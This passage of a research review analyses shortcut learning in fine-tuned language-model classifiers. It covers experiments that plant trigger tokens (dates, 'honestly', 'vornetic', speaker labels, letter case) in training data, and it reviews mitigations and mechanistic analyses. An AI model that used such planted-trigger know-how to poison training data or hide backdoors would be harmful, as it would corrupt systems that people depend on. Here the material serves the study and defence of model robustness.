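Fine-tuned models also learn to use tokens that were unrelated to the task before training, such as the quotation mark that Du and colleagues added to entailment examples. In the 2026 competitions, the planted items included "walnut", the invented word "vornetic" and a random character string. Many of these were much stronger after fine-tuning than expected from their effect on the average activation.

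Averaging may explain part of the difference. In a passage of 150 tokens, each token has 1/150 of the weight, so one unusual token has little effect on the average unless it changes the vectors of the tokens after it. A fine-tuned model can learn to attend to that token and carry its information to the end of the passage. The researchers suspect that attention is the reason but did not establish this.

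Extractability can broadly account for planted tokens. A language model gives every token its own input vector, and Rizwan and colleagues found that a linear probe could identify tokens very accurately in the earliest layers. The model can detect "vornetic" without having learned a meaning for it, because the word's pieces form an unusual sequence. Fine-tuning then only has to connect that sequence to a label.

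But if any distinct token is easy to extract, extractability can't explain why a model relies on one word and not another. Detecting a single token doesn't require pretraining either, since the LSTM trained from scratch could easily detect a single number. For single words, pretraining may mainly change how easily the model can use other features. A model that already detects sentiment well has an easy alternative to "Spielberg", so it is less likely to rely on the name than a model that doesn't. Which of the many easy words becomes the shortcut would then depend on their frequency and reliability.

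Arbitrary tokens can still differ in MDL. Cruz and colleagues measured 107 or 127 bits for the dollar sign, depending on its position, and 169 for the hash sign, though neither sign had a natural link to the rewarded sentiment. An experimenter could test whether such differences matter by planting many tokens with the same frequency, position and reliability and checking whether those with lower MDL gain more influence. If all the tokens gained about the same influence, the view would explain little about single words beyond the fact that models can tell them apart.

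### Gradients on features that are easy to extract

This view predicts that an easily extracted feature will produce a larger gradient than an equally frequent and reliable one that is harder to extract. Consider a frozen encoder with a trainable head $v$. Suppose word $j$ adds a vector of length $a_j$ to the summary, in a direction $u_j$ at right angles to the other words' directions. The word's effective weight is $\theta_j=a_j\,(v\cdot u_j)$, and with very small steps it changes at the rate

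$$\frac{d\theta_j}{dt}=-a_j^2\,G_j,$$

where $G_j$ is again the sum of the residuals for the reviews that contain the word. One factor of $a_j$ comes from the gradient on the head and the other from the word's effect on the score. In the invented reviews, the sums were −80 for "Spielberg" and −30 for "excellent". If the pretrained model gives "excellent" twice the length, its weight starts growing at a rate of 120 against 80. Pretraining can thus reverse the order set by frequency.

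Hermann, Mobahi and colleagues (2023), in *On the Foundations of Shortcut Learning*, studied a similar property, which they call availability, by changing the scale of features in artificial data. In one experiment, the genuine feature was right 90% of the time and the shortcut 85%, but the shortcut's scale was 64 times as large. Networks with nonlinear hidden layers relied on the shortcut more than the best possible classifier would, and deeper networks relied on it even more. Using an approximate neural tangent kernel, they also proved that a linear network has no such bias, while a network with one layer of ReLU units (a common nonlinear unit) favours the more available of two equally reliable features. In the frozen-encoder example, scale likewise doesn't change the best solution, because the head can make up for a short vector with a larger weight, but it does affect the speed of learning.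 All this evidence comes from artificial data and images.

The prediction fits the view that shortcuts have larger gradients, but for a different reason. Gilligan-Lee and colleagues expect large gradients when the pretrained model assigns an output low probability. In the view described here, the gradient is large because the model represents an input clearly. Both reasons can apply to the random string in the 2026 competitions, which is improbable as text but easy to detect.

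This view is harder to separate from the view that shortcuts are learned first, because MDL itself measures how fast a model learns a feature. The two views differ on the effect of the order of training examples, which should matter less if extractability decides the outcome. When Du and colleagues put the most biased examples first, the results gave little support to a lasting effect of order.

On this view, the shortcut could also lie in the tail of $\Delta W$. The model may need only a small weight change to connect a name it already recognizes to a label, as the wrapper experiments suggest, and that change could end up among the weaker singular directions. But the same reasoning applies to "excellent", so we can't predict from extractability alone that the shortcut will be weaker than the task.

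More distinctively, the view predicts that different pretrained models can use different shortcuts after fine-tuning on the same data. Ravuru and Srivastava's comparison fits this prediction, since RoBERTa did not use three signs of contradiction that BERT learned from the same examples. The difference in pretraining is a plausible cause, but they did not measure how extractable those signs were in either model.

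## Do fine-tuned classifiers rely on shortcut words more than before?

Fine-tuning clearly makes a model rely on a planted marker that always predicts the label. In Sun and Troitskii's IMDB experiment, the group gap rose from almost zero before fine-tuning to 0.83 after. The evidence on weaker or naturally occurring shortcuts is less clear, partly because few studies took measurements before fine-tuning.

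Most studies compare a model fine-tuned on data containing the shortcut with one fine-tuned on clean data. Both models gain confidence from fine-tuning, so the difference between them isolates what the shortcut added. A model should rely very little on a planted token before fine-tuning if the token has no earlier link to the label, so using the model before fine-tuning as the baseline should give a similar answer. The two baselines could give very different answers for a word like "gay", which a pretrained model may already associate with hostile text.

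### Encoders before and after fine-tuning

In *Pathologies of Pre-trained Language Models in Few-shot Fine-tuning*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2022) compared BERT and RoBERTa before and after fine-tuning on at most 1% of the training data for sentiment, NLI and paraphrase detection. They estimated each word's influence with Shapley values, which average how much the prediction changes when the word is added to different subsets of the other words. They then used LMI to find which influential words were associated with each predicted label.

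Before fine-tuning, BERT classified nearly every IMDB review as positive, with an accuracy of 49.7%. It based these predictions mostly on common words unrelated to sentiment. Training on nine reviews raised accuracy to 60.3%, and BERT predicted "negative" more often, but it still relied on common words such as stop words. "Bad" and "good" appeared among the top words behind its predictions only after training on about ten times as many reviews, when accuracy reached 84.7%.

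The bag-of-words model gives one reason why stop words come first. Nine reviews can't split evenly between two labels, so a word that appears in all nine has a first gradient with a magnitude of at least 0.5, as large as that of a genuine word that appears in only one. With more reviews, the gradients on genuine words add up, while those on stop words mostly cancel.

This isn't clear evidence of amplification, because BERT already relied on stop words before fine-tuning, through an untrained classification head with arbitrary weights. The method also ranks words against each other, so BERT's reliance on "the" could have grown even as "bad" overtook it in the ranking.

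Bihani and Rayz (2024), in *The Reliability Paradox*, made a similar comparison with BERT, RoBERTa, ALBERT, DeBERTa and BART on eight datasets. They adapted the method that Du, Manjunatha and colleagues had used on MultiNLI. They counted a prediction as shortcut-based if any of its three most influential words was in the top 5% by local mutual information with the predicted label. After fine-tuning, 92–97% of predictions were shortcut-based on AG News, a set of news stories sorted by topic, but only 51–67% were on CoLA, where the model judges whether a sentence is grammatical.

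Bihani and Rayz treat anything over 50% as more than chance, but chance could be much higher, as with the MultiNLI figures. If 40% of the words in a typical sentence were in the top 5%, three words picked at random would include at least one of them 78% of the time. The measure also counts words that are genuinely relevant to the task. In "This is awesome!", it counts both "awesome" and the exclamation mark as shortcuts, so a model that learns the task properly can appear to rely more on shortcuts.

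For some models, the share of shortcut-based predictions fell after fine-tuning, especially on CoLA. Bihani and Rayz attribute this to the varied contexts in which CoLA's words appear. This is plausible because a word equally common in grammatical and ungrammatical sentences gets a summed gradient near zero.

But the measure could also fall without any change in reliance. It compares influential words with the list for the predicted label, and an untrained head may give almost every sentence the same label. The score before fine-tuning would then depend on one label's list and the score afterwards on both, so the same influential words could produce different scores. The measure also uses only the size of a word's influence, so it counts words that pushed against the prediction. The CoLA exception is a real change in the measure, but it is weak evidence that any model came to rely less on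 a shortcut word.

Some of the fine-tuned models had barely learned their task. From the figures that Bihani and Rayz report, RoBERTa's F1 on detecting irony works out to about 34 out of 100, which is worse than random guessing. A comparison that includes such a model is weak evidence about the effects of successful fine-tuning.

### A planted word of graded strength

Zhou, Tang and colleagues (2024), in *Navigating the Shortcut Maze*, varied how strongly one word predicted the label. They removed "honestly" from Yelp reviews, then inserted it with a probability that rose by 25 percentage points per star, from 0% for one star to 100% for five. They multiplied these probabilities by a strength $\lambda$ of 1, 0.8 or 0.6. They did the same with four emotion labels in Go Emotions, a set of short comments.

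The table gives the difference in accuracy, in percentage points, between a test set with the training pattern at full strength and one with the pattern reversed.

| Model | Dataset | $\lambda=1$ | $\lambda=0.8$ | $\lambda=0.6$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| BERT | Yelp | 27.0 | 8.5 | 2.8 |
| Llama 2 7B | Yelp | 4.6 | 2.1 | 0.7 |
| BERT | Go Emotions | 71.2 | 30.8 | 5.5 |
| Llama 2 7B | Go Emotions | 48.9 | 34.9 | 11.3 |

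Zhou and colleagues have no results from before fine-tuning and no model trained on clean data. Their comparison of weaker and stronger correlations partly makes up for this, because the same model on the same task relied more on "honestly" when the word was more strongly correlated with the label.

The difference shrinks much faster than $\lambda$ does. On Yelp, a review with "honestly" has a 40% chance of having five stars at every value of $\lambda$, but the chance for a review without it rises from zero at $\lambda=1$ to 6.7% at 0.8 and 11.4% at 0.6. At $\lambda=1$, the training data contain no counterexamples to the rule that a review without "honestly" has fewer than five stars. At 0.8, they contain about 380, because that many of the 1,900 five-star reviews lack the word. BERT's accuracy on unaltered reviews was 54.0% after training at $\lambda=1$ and 61.0% after training at 0.6, so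 learning from the word's absence also hurt it on ordinary text.

An attribution test is consistent with the accuracy results. Zhou and colleagues estimated that "honestly" added an average of 1.58 to BERT's output for five stars at full strength and 0.53 at $\lambda=0.8$. Other words had an average effect close to zero.

Zhou and colleagues also replaced "honestly" with 15 interchangeable phrases, such as "to be honest" and "frankly speaking". Each phrase was a fifteenth as common as "honestly" had been, but BERT's difference on Yelp fell only from 27.0 to 18.7 points. This fits the idea that words with similar vectors add to each other's updates, although some of the phrases also share words.

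### One planted date

Real datasets often contain leftover web markup, dates or other metadata that happen to correlate with one label. In *LoRA Users Beware*, Mateos Salles, Goyal and colleagues (2025) studied how such flaws affect LoRA classifiers by adding dates, country names or HTML tags to the training examples of only one class.

In the most extreme experiment, every training example of one class contained one date. The researchers then put a date into all 25,000 test examples and counted the predictions.

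| Training data | Predicted class 0 | Predicted class 1 |
|---|---|---|
| No planted dates | 14,003 | 10,997 |
| Dates in class 0 | 24,686 | 314 |
| Dates in class 1 | 512 | 24,488 |

A single date therefore controlled at least 98% of the predictions. Mateos Salles (2026) explains in *When Efficiency Enables Shortcuts*, a thesis that extends the earlier paper, that the first row describes a model after ordinary fine-tuning on clean data. The thesis adds that different examples generally contained different dates. The model had therefore learned to respond to dates as a category, which makes this shortcut more like the identity terms in CivilComments than like a single name such as "Spielberg".

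The planted dates had no counterexamples, so fine-tuning could easily amplify the classifier's reliance on them. The result shows how strong that reliance can become, but a natural shortcut word with some counterexamples should affect predictions less.

Cleaning the text doesn't reliably remove such flaws. When Mateos Salles and colleagues had language models paraphrase the data, the paraphrases usually dropped markup and exclamation marks but kept dates and country names. In one experiment, planted tokens changed predictions 50.1% of the time without paraphrasing and 18.8% of the time with it. The tokens that remain are those that read like part of the content, as most natural shortcut words do.

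### Does LoRA's rank matter?

Mateos Salles and colleagues also planted tokens in only half of the examples of one class. Light planting added one token to each of these examples, and heavy planting added a number of tokens equal to 10% of the example's length. They measured balanced accuracy (the average of the accuracies on each class) on a test set with the same planting, then subtracted the balanced accuracy on clean text.

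They conclude that a higher rank makes a model rely more on the tokens when planting is light and less when it is heavy. The table gives this difference, in percentage points, for a model with 335 million weights on IMDB.

| Planted token | Planting | Rank 1 | Rank 16 | Rank 32 | Rank 64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Country name | Light | 0.67 | 2.07 | 2.91 | 3.00 |
| HTML tag | Light | 0.74 | 1.79 | 2.45 | 2.84 |
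| Date | Light | 4.21 | 4.07 | 3.82 | 3.62 |
| Country name | Heavy | 8.25 | 4.40 | 4.16 | 3.92 |
| HTML tag | Heavy | 9.91 | 4.72 | 4.54 | 4.26 |
| Date | Heavy | 11.54 | 4.58 | 4.25 | 3.95 |

Dates are an exception to the rule for light planting, which Mateos Salles acknowledges in the thesis.

The heavy-planting result may reflect how well the model learned the task more than how much it relied on the tokens. In this test, the tokens always point to the right label, so they can raise accuracy only by correcting mistakes. Suppose there are $C$ classes, a share $q$ of one class contains the tokens, and the model gets a share $e$ of that class wrong on clean text. Then

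$$\text{difference}\le\frac{q\,e}{C}.$$

If there are two classes and the token is planted in half the reviews of one class, the difference can be at most 25 points times $e$, the model's error rate on clean reviews in that class. A model that misclassifies 16% of those clean reviews can't show a difference above 4 points, even if it follows the token every time. On a question-answering dataset with five answer options, the difference can be at most 10 points, and several models reached that limit. They must have answered nearly all the clean examples of that class incorrectly, then answered correctly when the token was added.

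A rank-1 model that learns the task slowly makes more mistakes for the tokens to correct, so it can show a larger difference. The difference also shrank with longer training. In the smallest model, with 22 million weights, it fell at rank 1 from 20.1 points after 500 steps to 5.3 after 30,000. Mateos Salles and colleagues stress that the problem remained after longer training, though the difference had fallen by almost three-quarters. It is unclear whether the model relied less on the dates or just made fewer mistakes on clean reviews.

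The light-planting result is more convincing. In the smallest model, accuracy on clean text stayed roughly flat as rank increased, so the number of mistakes the token could correct hardly changed. The growing difference therefore probably reflects more reliance on the token. A better test for both settings would add the token to texts from the wrong class and count how many correct predictions it overturned.

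Mateos Salles explains the reversal with an assumption similar to GRASP's: the shortcut needs only one direction of $\Delta W$, while the task needs many. In this account, when planting is light, the shortcut alone nearly minimizes the loss, so extra rank makes the model respond more strongly to it. When planting is heavy, the shortcut's gradient fades early, and the model uses the extra directions for the task.

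But light and heavy planting put the token in the same share of examples, so it was an equally good predictor in both. If half of one class contains the token and the two classes are equally common, a model that uses only the token can reach an average loss of about 0.48, compared with 0.69 for guessing. Using the genuine words could therefore still reduce the loss substantially, even with light planting. Another possible explanation, which nobody has tested directly, is that a rank-1 update has trouble picking out one token among hundreds in a short run, but easily detects dates when there is one for every ten tokens of the original text.

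Classifiers also rely on planted tokens after full fine-tuning, so LoRA is not the cause. The thesis reports differences of 1.5 to 14.8 points for five models fully fine-tuned on IMDB. The difference for Llama 3.2 3B was 6.2 points, compared with at most 1.4 points at any LoRA rank with heavy planting.

### Capital letters and speaker labels

In *Measuring and Mitigating Shortcut Reliance in Language Models with Probe-Based Representation Entanglement*, Singh (2026) made letter case a shortcut by putting negative sentences from SST-2, a set of short film-review excerpts, in capitals and positive ones in lower case. Singh then fine-tuned Llama 3.2 1B and Gemma 3 1B on these sentences. The baseline was again a model fine-tuned on clean data.

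When 99% of the training examples had the shortcut, Llama's accuracy on unaltered sentences fell from 93.2% to 49.0%, and Gemma's from 91.8% to 60.2%. With the shortcut in 90% of examples, Llama was already 14.4 points more accurate on test sentences with the shortcut than on unaltered ones.

This result concerns letter case, which affects every word in the sentence, rather than a single shortcut word. The commonly used release of SST-2 is entirely in lower case. If Singh used that release, every unaltered test sentence had the format that went with the "positive" label in training. A model that followed only the format would label all of them positive and be right about half the time, which is what Llama scored. Its low accuracy would then show that the format overrode the sentiment, rather than that the model had lost the ability to recognize sentiment.

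In a separate set of runs with the shortcut at 99%, Llama scored 69.6% on unaltered sentences, up from 49.0% in the earlier runs. The separate runs had 10,000 training examples, while the earlier ones appear to have had 2,000. If so, the number of unaltered training examples rose from about 20 to 100, which could explain Llama's improvement. But Gemma scored 61.2%, barely more than before, so adding more unaltered examples doesn't always help.

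Another of Singh's shortcuts, closer to a planted word, began positive sentences with "Speaker 1:" and negative ones with "Speaker 2:". In the larger runs at 99%, Llama scored 86.0% and Gemma 88.2% on unaltered sentences. Singh treats this as a case where the model can detect a shortcut without much harm.

That conclusion is too strong. The same models scored 100.0% and 99.7% with the right speaker label, so they did use the label when it was there. Both classes had a label in training, so a missing label didn't point to either class, whereas the lower-case format and a missing date did. Accuracy on unaltered sentences therefore shows how well the models could still classify sentiment from the words, but not whether the label overrides them. Testing that would require positive sentences that begin with "Speaker 2:".

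### Does the training objective matter?

All the classifiers discussed so far learned from labelled examples by supervised fine-tuning. *Assessing Robustness to Spurious Correlations in Post-Training Language Models* (Shuieh, Singhal and colleagues, 2025) compared this method with two kinds of preference tuning. Direct preference optimization (DPO) trains a model on pairs of responses and makes the better one more likely relative to the worse one. Kahneman-Tversky optimization (KTO) trains it on individual responses, each labelled good or bad.

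Shuieh and colleagues used Llama 3 models with 3, 8 and 70 billion weights, which wrote answers instead of choosing a label. In one experiment, only the correct solutions to arithmetic problems contained "the", "number" or "in". In another, the preferred response to a question about a document was always "no answer". They applied each pattern to 10% or 90% of the training data. The table gives accuracy averaged over the three models.

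| Task and pattern | Method | Accuracy at 10% (%) | Accuracy at 90% (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arithmetic, planted word | Supervised | 55.1 | 56.7 |
| Arithmetic, planted word | DPO | 77.5 | 78.1 |
| Arithmetic, planted word | KTO | 80.2 | 80.7 |
| Documents, planted word | Supervised | 46.6 | 46.9 |
| Documents, planted word | DPO | 30.5 | 30.7 |
| Documents, planted word | KTO | 31.1 | 30.6 |
| Documents, "no answer" | Supervised | 46.5 | 10.8 |
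| Documents, "no answer" | DPO | 30.9 | 28.4 |
| Documents, "no answer" | KTO | 30.7 | 20.0 |

The planted words made almost no difference to accuracy. But a solution can contain "number" and still be correct, so a model could have learned to insert the word without losing accuracy. We therefore can't conclude from the experiment that the models ignored it. The "no answer" pattern does prevent correct answers, and with that pattern, supervised fine-tuning lowered accuracy far more than DPO did.

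This may be because the supervised runs made three passes through the data at a learning rate of 0.00002, while the DPO runs made only one at 0.000003. A model that changes less will pick up less of a shortcut, whatever its objective. The baseline was also the 10% condition, rather than the model before tuning or one trained on clean data. The planted words are ones the model writes, so the results are little evidence of how a classifier treats "Spielberg" in a review it only reads.

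Two other changes to a classifier's training objective are easy to analyze in simple cases. One is to compute the loss on every token of the review as well as on the label. A left-to-right model predicts the review's tokens before it reaches the label, so the gradients from those tokens are the same whichever label follows. These gradients can't directly link "Spielberg" to "positive", although they change weights that the classifier also uses.

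The other approach is to train a generative classifier, which estimates how likely the whole review is under each label and picks the label that makes it most likely. The simplest version, naive Bayes, treats words as independent once the label is known. In the invented reviews, "Spielberg" appears in 36% of the positive reviews and 4% of the negative ones, so its weight is $\log(0.36/0.04)\approx2.20$. Adding "excellent" leaves this weight unchanged, whereas it lowered the final weight of "Spielberg" in the ordinary bag-of-words classifier from 2.20 to 1.95.

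With this generative objective, the shortcut can't slow the learning of the genuine word, so there would be no gradient starvation. The model would still rely on the shortcut, because the genuine word can't reduce the shortcut's weight. A fine-tuned language model doesn't treat words as independent, though, so a real generative classifier could behave differently.

### Larger models

A larger model doesn't necessarily rely less on a shortcut. The table shows how much macro F1, which weights all classes equally, fell between the test set with the training pattern and the one with the pattern reversed. The results are from Zhou and colleagues, with the shortcut word "honestly" at full strength.

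| Model | Yelp (points) | Go Emotions (points) |
|---|---|---|
| BERT (110 million weights) | 31.0 | 48.1 |
| Llama 2 7B | 4.2 | 32.0 |
| Llama 3 8B | 9.9 | 22.9 |
| Llama 2 13B | 56.2 | 11.0 |

The 13-billion-parameter model had the largest fall on Yelp but the smallest on Go Emotions. Neither fall was statistically significant, so its results probably varied a lot between runs. Zhou and colleagues also fine-tuned all of BERT but used a form of LoRA for the Llama models, so the table doesn't isolate the effect of model size.

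The difficulty of the genuine task may matter more. Llama 2 7B relied little on "honestly" in Yelp reviews, where it had 9,500 training examples and genuine words that are easy to interpret. It relied on the word much more in Go Emotions, where it had 1,619 short comments and had to separate similar emotions such as joy and excitement. We would expect this difference because the residuals are small on examples that the pretrained model already gets right. But the datasets also differ in other ways, so testing this explanation requires varying difficulty alone.

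Even a capable model can come to rely on a shortcut when its training data has few or no counterexamples. Mateos Salles and colleagues trained Mistral Small, which has 24 billion weights, on IMDB with dates heavily planted in half of the positive reviews. Its balanced accuracy was 12.3 points higher with the dates than without them. By the limit above, it must have misclassified at least 49% of the positive reviews when they had no date. A model of this size can normally recognize a positive review, so it had probably learned to treat a missing date as a sign of a negative one, though an unstable training run could also produce such a result. Llama 3 8B differed by less than 1 point under the same kind of planting, but that could be because it made few mistakes on clean reviews.

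The largest model in these experiments is the 70-billion-parameter Llama that Shuieh and colleagues tuned to write answers. After supervised fine-tuning, its accuracy was 47.2% when "no answer" was the preferred response in 10% of the data, but 7.0% when it was preferred in 90%. Size alone didn't protect the model from a pattern in most of its training data. With DPO, the same change in the data lowered accuracy only from 34.8% to 33.3%.

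Today's strongest models are more capable than any of these, so the effect sizes may not carry over. The effect of counterexamples should carry over better, because it comes from the data and the loss. If every training example with a certain word has the same label, no example penalizes a model for relying on that word, however large the model is. A more capable model should need the word less often, so on an easy task a shortcut with some counterexamples may gain little influence. Its influence is most likely to grow on ambiguous texts.

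## Where in the network the shortcut is stored and read

Accuracy tests can show that a fine-tuned classifier relies on "Spielberg", but not which part of the model is responsible. The classification head may have learned to use a name that the encoder already represented clearly, or the encoder may have changed so that the name's vector now resembles the vector of a word of praise. Attention also has to carry information from the name to the position where the model makes its prediction. Researchers can look for the weights that store the link between word and label, and the layers and tokens through which the model reads the word.

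### Shortcut words that move towards sentiment words

Chew, Lin and colleagues (2023), in *Understanding and Mitigating Spurious Correlations in Text Classification with Neighborhood Analysis*, looked for changes in the encoder. They filtered a sample of Amazon reviews so that every training review containing "book" was positive and every one containing "movie" was negative. They also filtered online comments so that every one containing "people" was toxic. Then they fine-tuned RoBERTa on the filtered data.

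Researchers gave the model each word by itself before and after fine-tuning, averaged the last layer's output, and listed the words with the most similar vectors. They did the same for "Spielberg" in the unfiltered film-review dataset SST-2, where 92% of examples containing the name are positive.

| Word | Some nearest neighbours before fine-tuning | Some nearest neighbours after |
|---|---|---|
| movie | film, music, picture | flawed, disappointing, wasted |
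| book | cook, store, library | perfect, amazingly, remarkable |
| Spielberg | spiegel, rosenberg, goldberg | exquisite, lasting, remarkable |

To measure the change, Chew and colleagues define a spurious score. Let $n_i$ be a word's $i$-th nearest neighbour before fine-tuning and $n_i'$ its $i$-th nearest neighbour afterwards. A reference model $f^*$, trained on unfiltered data, gives the probability that each neighbour is positive (or toxic, for the comments). The score is the average change over the top $K=100$ neighbours:

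$$\frac{1}{K}\sum_{i=1}^{K}\left|f^*(n_i)-f^*(n_i')\right|.$$

The score for "movie" was 67.4 after training on the filtered reviews and 0.09 after training on unfiltered ones. For "people" the scores were 28.72 and 2.79. The control word "film" scored 0.03 in both cases. The scores are presumably in percentage points, since a probability can't change by more than 1.

The result for "film" is surprising because the word was one of the nearest neighbours of "movie" before fine-tuning. In the simple neural classifier, an update to one word also changes the weight of words with similar vectors, so "film" should have changed too. The reviews that contain "film" but not "movie" may have prevented this, since the filter did not change their labels. A pretrained encoder can evidently separate two near-synonyms if they relate differently to the labels in the training data.

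Chew and colleagues argue that shortcut words gain their influence by becoming misaligned with genuine words in this way, but the evidence doesn't show that the misalignment is the cause. For a head to give "book" a high positive score, the encoder's output for "book" must have a large component in the direction that the head scores as positive, and so must its output for "perfect". Some similarity between the two outputs is therefore part of having learned the shortcut, and need not be its cause. The new neighbours do show that fine-tuning changed the encoder's output, rather than only training a head on fixed vectors.

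The spurious score is also a rough way to find shortcuts that nobody planted. Human judges agreed that 5 or 6 of the 10 highest-scoring words in each dataset were spurious. In SST-2, the words they judged spurious include "not", although it can be genuine evidence of sentiment.

### Limiting changes to the pretrained model

If shortcuts do harm by changing the encoder, keeping it close to its pretrained state should help. Chew and colleagues tested four methods, which they call NFL (doN't Forget your Language):

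- Freezing the encoder and training only the head.
- Penalizing changes in each token's output vector, measured by cosine distance from the pretrained output.
- Penalizing the squared change in every weight, $\sum_i(\theta_i-\theta_i^0)^2$, where $\theta_i^0$ is the pretrained value.
- Prompt tuning, which freezes the pretrained weights and trains the head together with a short series of extra vectors that the model processes alongside the text.

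The table compares them with ordinary fine-tuning and with last-layer retraining, which trains a new head on unbiased data after ordinary fine-tuning. The biased test set is filtered the same way as the training data. Robust accuracy is the accuracy on unfiltered test examples that contain a shortcut word.

| Training method | Amazon, biased test (%) | Amazon, robust accuracy (%) | Comments, robust accuracy (%) |
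|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary fine-tuning | 95.7 | 53.3 | 50.3 |
| Frozen encoder | 89.5 | 77.3 | 70.3 |
| Penalty on output changes | 92.9 | 85.7 | 73.4 |
| Penalty on weight changes | 95.3 | 91.3 | 80.9 |
| Prompt tuning | 94.2 | 92.9 | 78.2 |
| Last layer retrained on 5% of the unbiased data | 93.6 | 83.1 | 75.0 |
| Last layer retrained on all the unbiased data | 93.4 | 88.9 | 78.0 |
| Fine-tuned on unbiased data only | 94.8 | 95.6 | 82.2 |

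Penalizing weight changes raised robust accuracy on Amazon by 38 points and lowered accuracy on the biased test by only 0.4 points. Chew and colleagues present NFL as needing no unbiased data. However, they seem to have chosen the penalty strengths after comparing robust accuracy at several settings, and a developer who doesn't know the shortcut could not make that comparison.

The four methods' spurious scores don't match their robust accuracy well. A frozen encoder can't change any word's neighbours, so its score is zero, yet it had the lowest robust accuracy of the four and did 12.2 points worse on the robust test than on the biased one. The penalty on outputs gave "movie" a lower score than the penalty on weights did (2.28 against 4.83), but its robust accuracy was 5.6 points lower. Preserving a word's neighbours is therefore not enough to prevent reliance on it, because a head can learn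 to use "movie" from the pretrained vectors.

The drop between the two Amazon tests was 12.2 points when the encoder was frozen and only the head was trained, and 42.4 points when everything was trained. As a rough estimate, then, most of the classifier's reliance on "book" and "movie" appeared only when fine-tuning could change the encoder, even though the frozen version trained for longer (20 passes through the data, compared with 6).

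### Is it enough to retrain the last layer?

Kirichenko and others proposed last-layer retraining, arguing that ordinary training already learns good enough features and that the last layer merely uses them badly. Chew and colleagues disagree because the shortcut also altered the features in their experiments. They point out that their best methods were more robust than last-layer retraining, even though the retraining used unbiased data.

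Their own figures partly support both sides. On Amazon, the model fine-tuned in the ordinary way on biased data had robust accuracy 42.3 points lower than the model trained on unbiased data. Retraining the head on all the unbiased data recovered 35.6 of those points, or 84%, and on the comments it recovered 87% of the gap. The encoder must still have represented most of the genuine evidence, since the new head could not have used it otherwise. The remaining loss is consistent with the claim that the encoder's features had deteriorated.

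Only two of the four NFL methods beat full last-layer retraining on Amazon, and on the comments, prompt tuning beat it by only 0.2 points. A developer with a few thousand unbiased examples could reasonably choose either approach, but last-layer retraining requires such examples.

### Shortcuts that stay separate from the task

A shortcut doesn't have to move in among the genuine words to affect predictions. In the experiments with capital letters and speaker labels, Singh trained two linear probes on each layer throughout fine-tuning, one to detect the sentiment and one to detect the shortcut. If the probes' weight vectors are $w_c$ and $w_s$, their alignment is

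$$\lvert\cos(w_c,w_s)\rvert=\frac{\lvert w_c\cdot w_s\rvert}{\lVert w_c\rVert\,\lVert w_s\rVert}.$$

When the shortcut was in 99% of the training data, the alignment between the direction for capital letters and the task's direction was 0.28 in Llama and 0.23 in Gemma. For speaker labels, the alignment was below 0.01 in both models, although the probes could easily detect the labels. Singh concludes that a shortcut does harm when its direction aligns with the task's direction, and that being detectable is not enough to make it harmful.

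In contrast to the findings about "book" and "movie", the two models used the speaker labels without aligning them with sentiment. A shortcut can still be harmful when its alignment with sentiment is low. If $w_c$ and $w_s$ are at right angles, a head with weights $v=a\,w_c+b\,w_s$ responds to both, and the shortcut overrides the sentiment whenever $b$ is large enough. The models' near-perfect scores with the right speaker label suggest that $b$ was not small.

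Singh also added a penalty on alignment to the training loss. When the shortcut was capital letters, the penalty raised accuracy on unaltered sentences by 10.0 points in both models. On MultiNLI, where the shortcut was word overlap, it raised accuracy on balanced data by the same amount in both. Four identical gains are very unlikely to occur by chance, so the size of the effect needs replication.

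### Attention heads that respond to actors' names

Each transformer layer has several attention heads, which pass information between tokens in parallel. Experiments from 2025 examined whether particular heads carry a shortcut. The researchers used actors' names in film reviews as the shortcut, much like "Spielberg", and controlled how the names related to the label so that they knew the names' effect on the prediction.

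One study found specific attention heads that focus on the names and push the model towards a label before it has processed the whole review. These heads led the model to settle on a label too early and bypass the context that should have decided it, although later words could still have outweighed the names.

Head-based token attribution builds on this finding by tracing such intermediate decisions back to the words that caused them. Unlike methods that start from the final prediction, it can show that a name had already pushed the model towards "positive" partway through the computation. The method detected shortcuts effectively in large language models. Switching off the heads it identified reduced the shortcut's effect, which is causal evidence that the model used them. However, this also removes anything else those heads do, so the remedy is less selective when the heads are less specialized.

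### Option names in a decision model

Khan, P and Shaik (November 2026), in *Deneb-Vritra*, found a more widely distributed mechanism in Laya, an encoder with 421 million weights and 28 layers. A user gives Laya a text, a question and several answer options, each with a name, such as "billing", and a one-sentence description. The model places a marker token before each option and computes the option's score from the marker's final vector.

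The shortcut here is the option's name, which the model may follow even when it doesn't match the description. To test this, Khan and colleagues moved every name to another option's description in 951 synthetic questions, then counted how often the model chose the option with the originally correct name. An option name is only a partial analogue of "Spielberg", because it normally carries real information about the answer and is part of the list of answers rather than the text being classified.

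Unlike in most other studies, the researchers tested the model before fine-tuning it themselves. The released model followed the name on 52.7% of questions, and their fine-tuned version did so on 58.8%. Three more runs with different random seeds gave 54.6%, 47.8% and 55.8%, so it is unclear whether fine-tuning amplified the shortcut. Names and descriptions always agreed in the fine-tuning data, so there was little reason to expect a change in either direction. The released model had also already been trained for this kind of decision, so the comparison doesn't show how much of the shortcut came from pretraining.

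To find where the model reads the name, Khan and colleagues blocked attention between chosen tokens in layers 14 to 17, counting from zero. The table gives the percentage of cases in which three versions of the model followed the name, on a sample of 320 questions.

| Version of the model | No block (%) | Marker can't attend to its name (%) | Marker can't attend to its description (%) |
|---|---|---|---|
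| Released | 54.1 | 28.1 | 63.4 |
| Fine-tuned | 66.9 | 16.2 | 86.2 |
| Fine-tuned with changed names | 11.2 | 4.7 | 55.9 |

In the fine-tuned model, blocking the name in these four layers removed most of the shortcut, while accuracy with the original names stayed at about 90%. Blocking it in the first eight layers had almost no effect. Attention from the marker to the question or the text also made little difference. In a separate test, the researchers copied the markers' vectors from a run with the original names into a run with moved names. Copying them at layer 13 began to repair the prediction, and copying them at layer 16 or later restored most of the correct option's lead, so the vectors must contain information about the names by about layer 16.

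Khan and colleagues found that no single attention head was responsible for name-following. Disabling the most influential head reduced name-following by 8.8 percentage points, and the ten most influential heads accounted for 29% of the summed effect. Across 448 heads, the correlation between how strongly a head attended to the names and how much it influenced name-following was only 0.01. The result for actors' names was different, but it came from a different type of model and a different kind of shortcut. An actor's name always has the same association, whereas Laya has to match changing option names against a text, which may require more heads.

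The last row of the table describes a model whose training data included extra copies with changed names. It followed the name much less often, but when the researchers hid the descriptions from the markers, it again followed the name on 55.9% of questions. The training had increased the description's influence without removing the model's ability to use the name. The reduction depended on giving the model counterexamples. In the full set of questions, the model followed the name 6.8% of the time after training with names moved to the wrong descriptions, but 51.6% of the time after training with names replaced by neutral strings such as letters.

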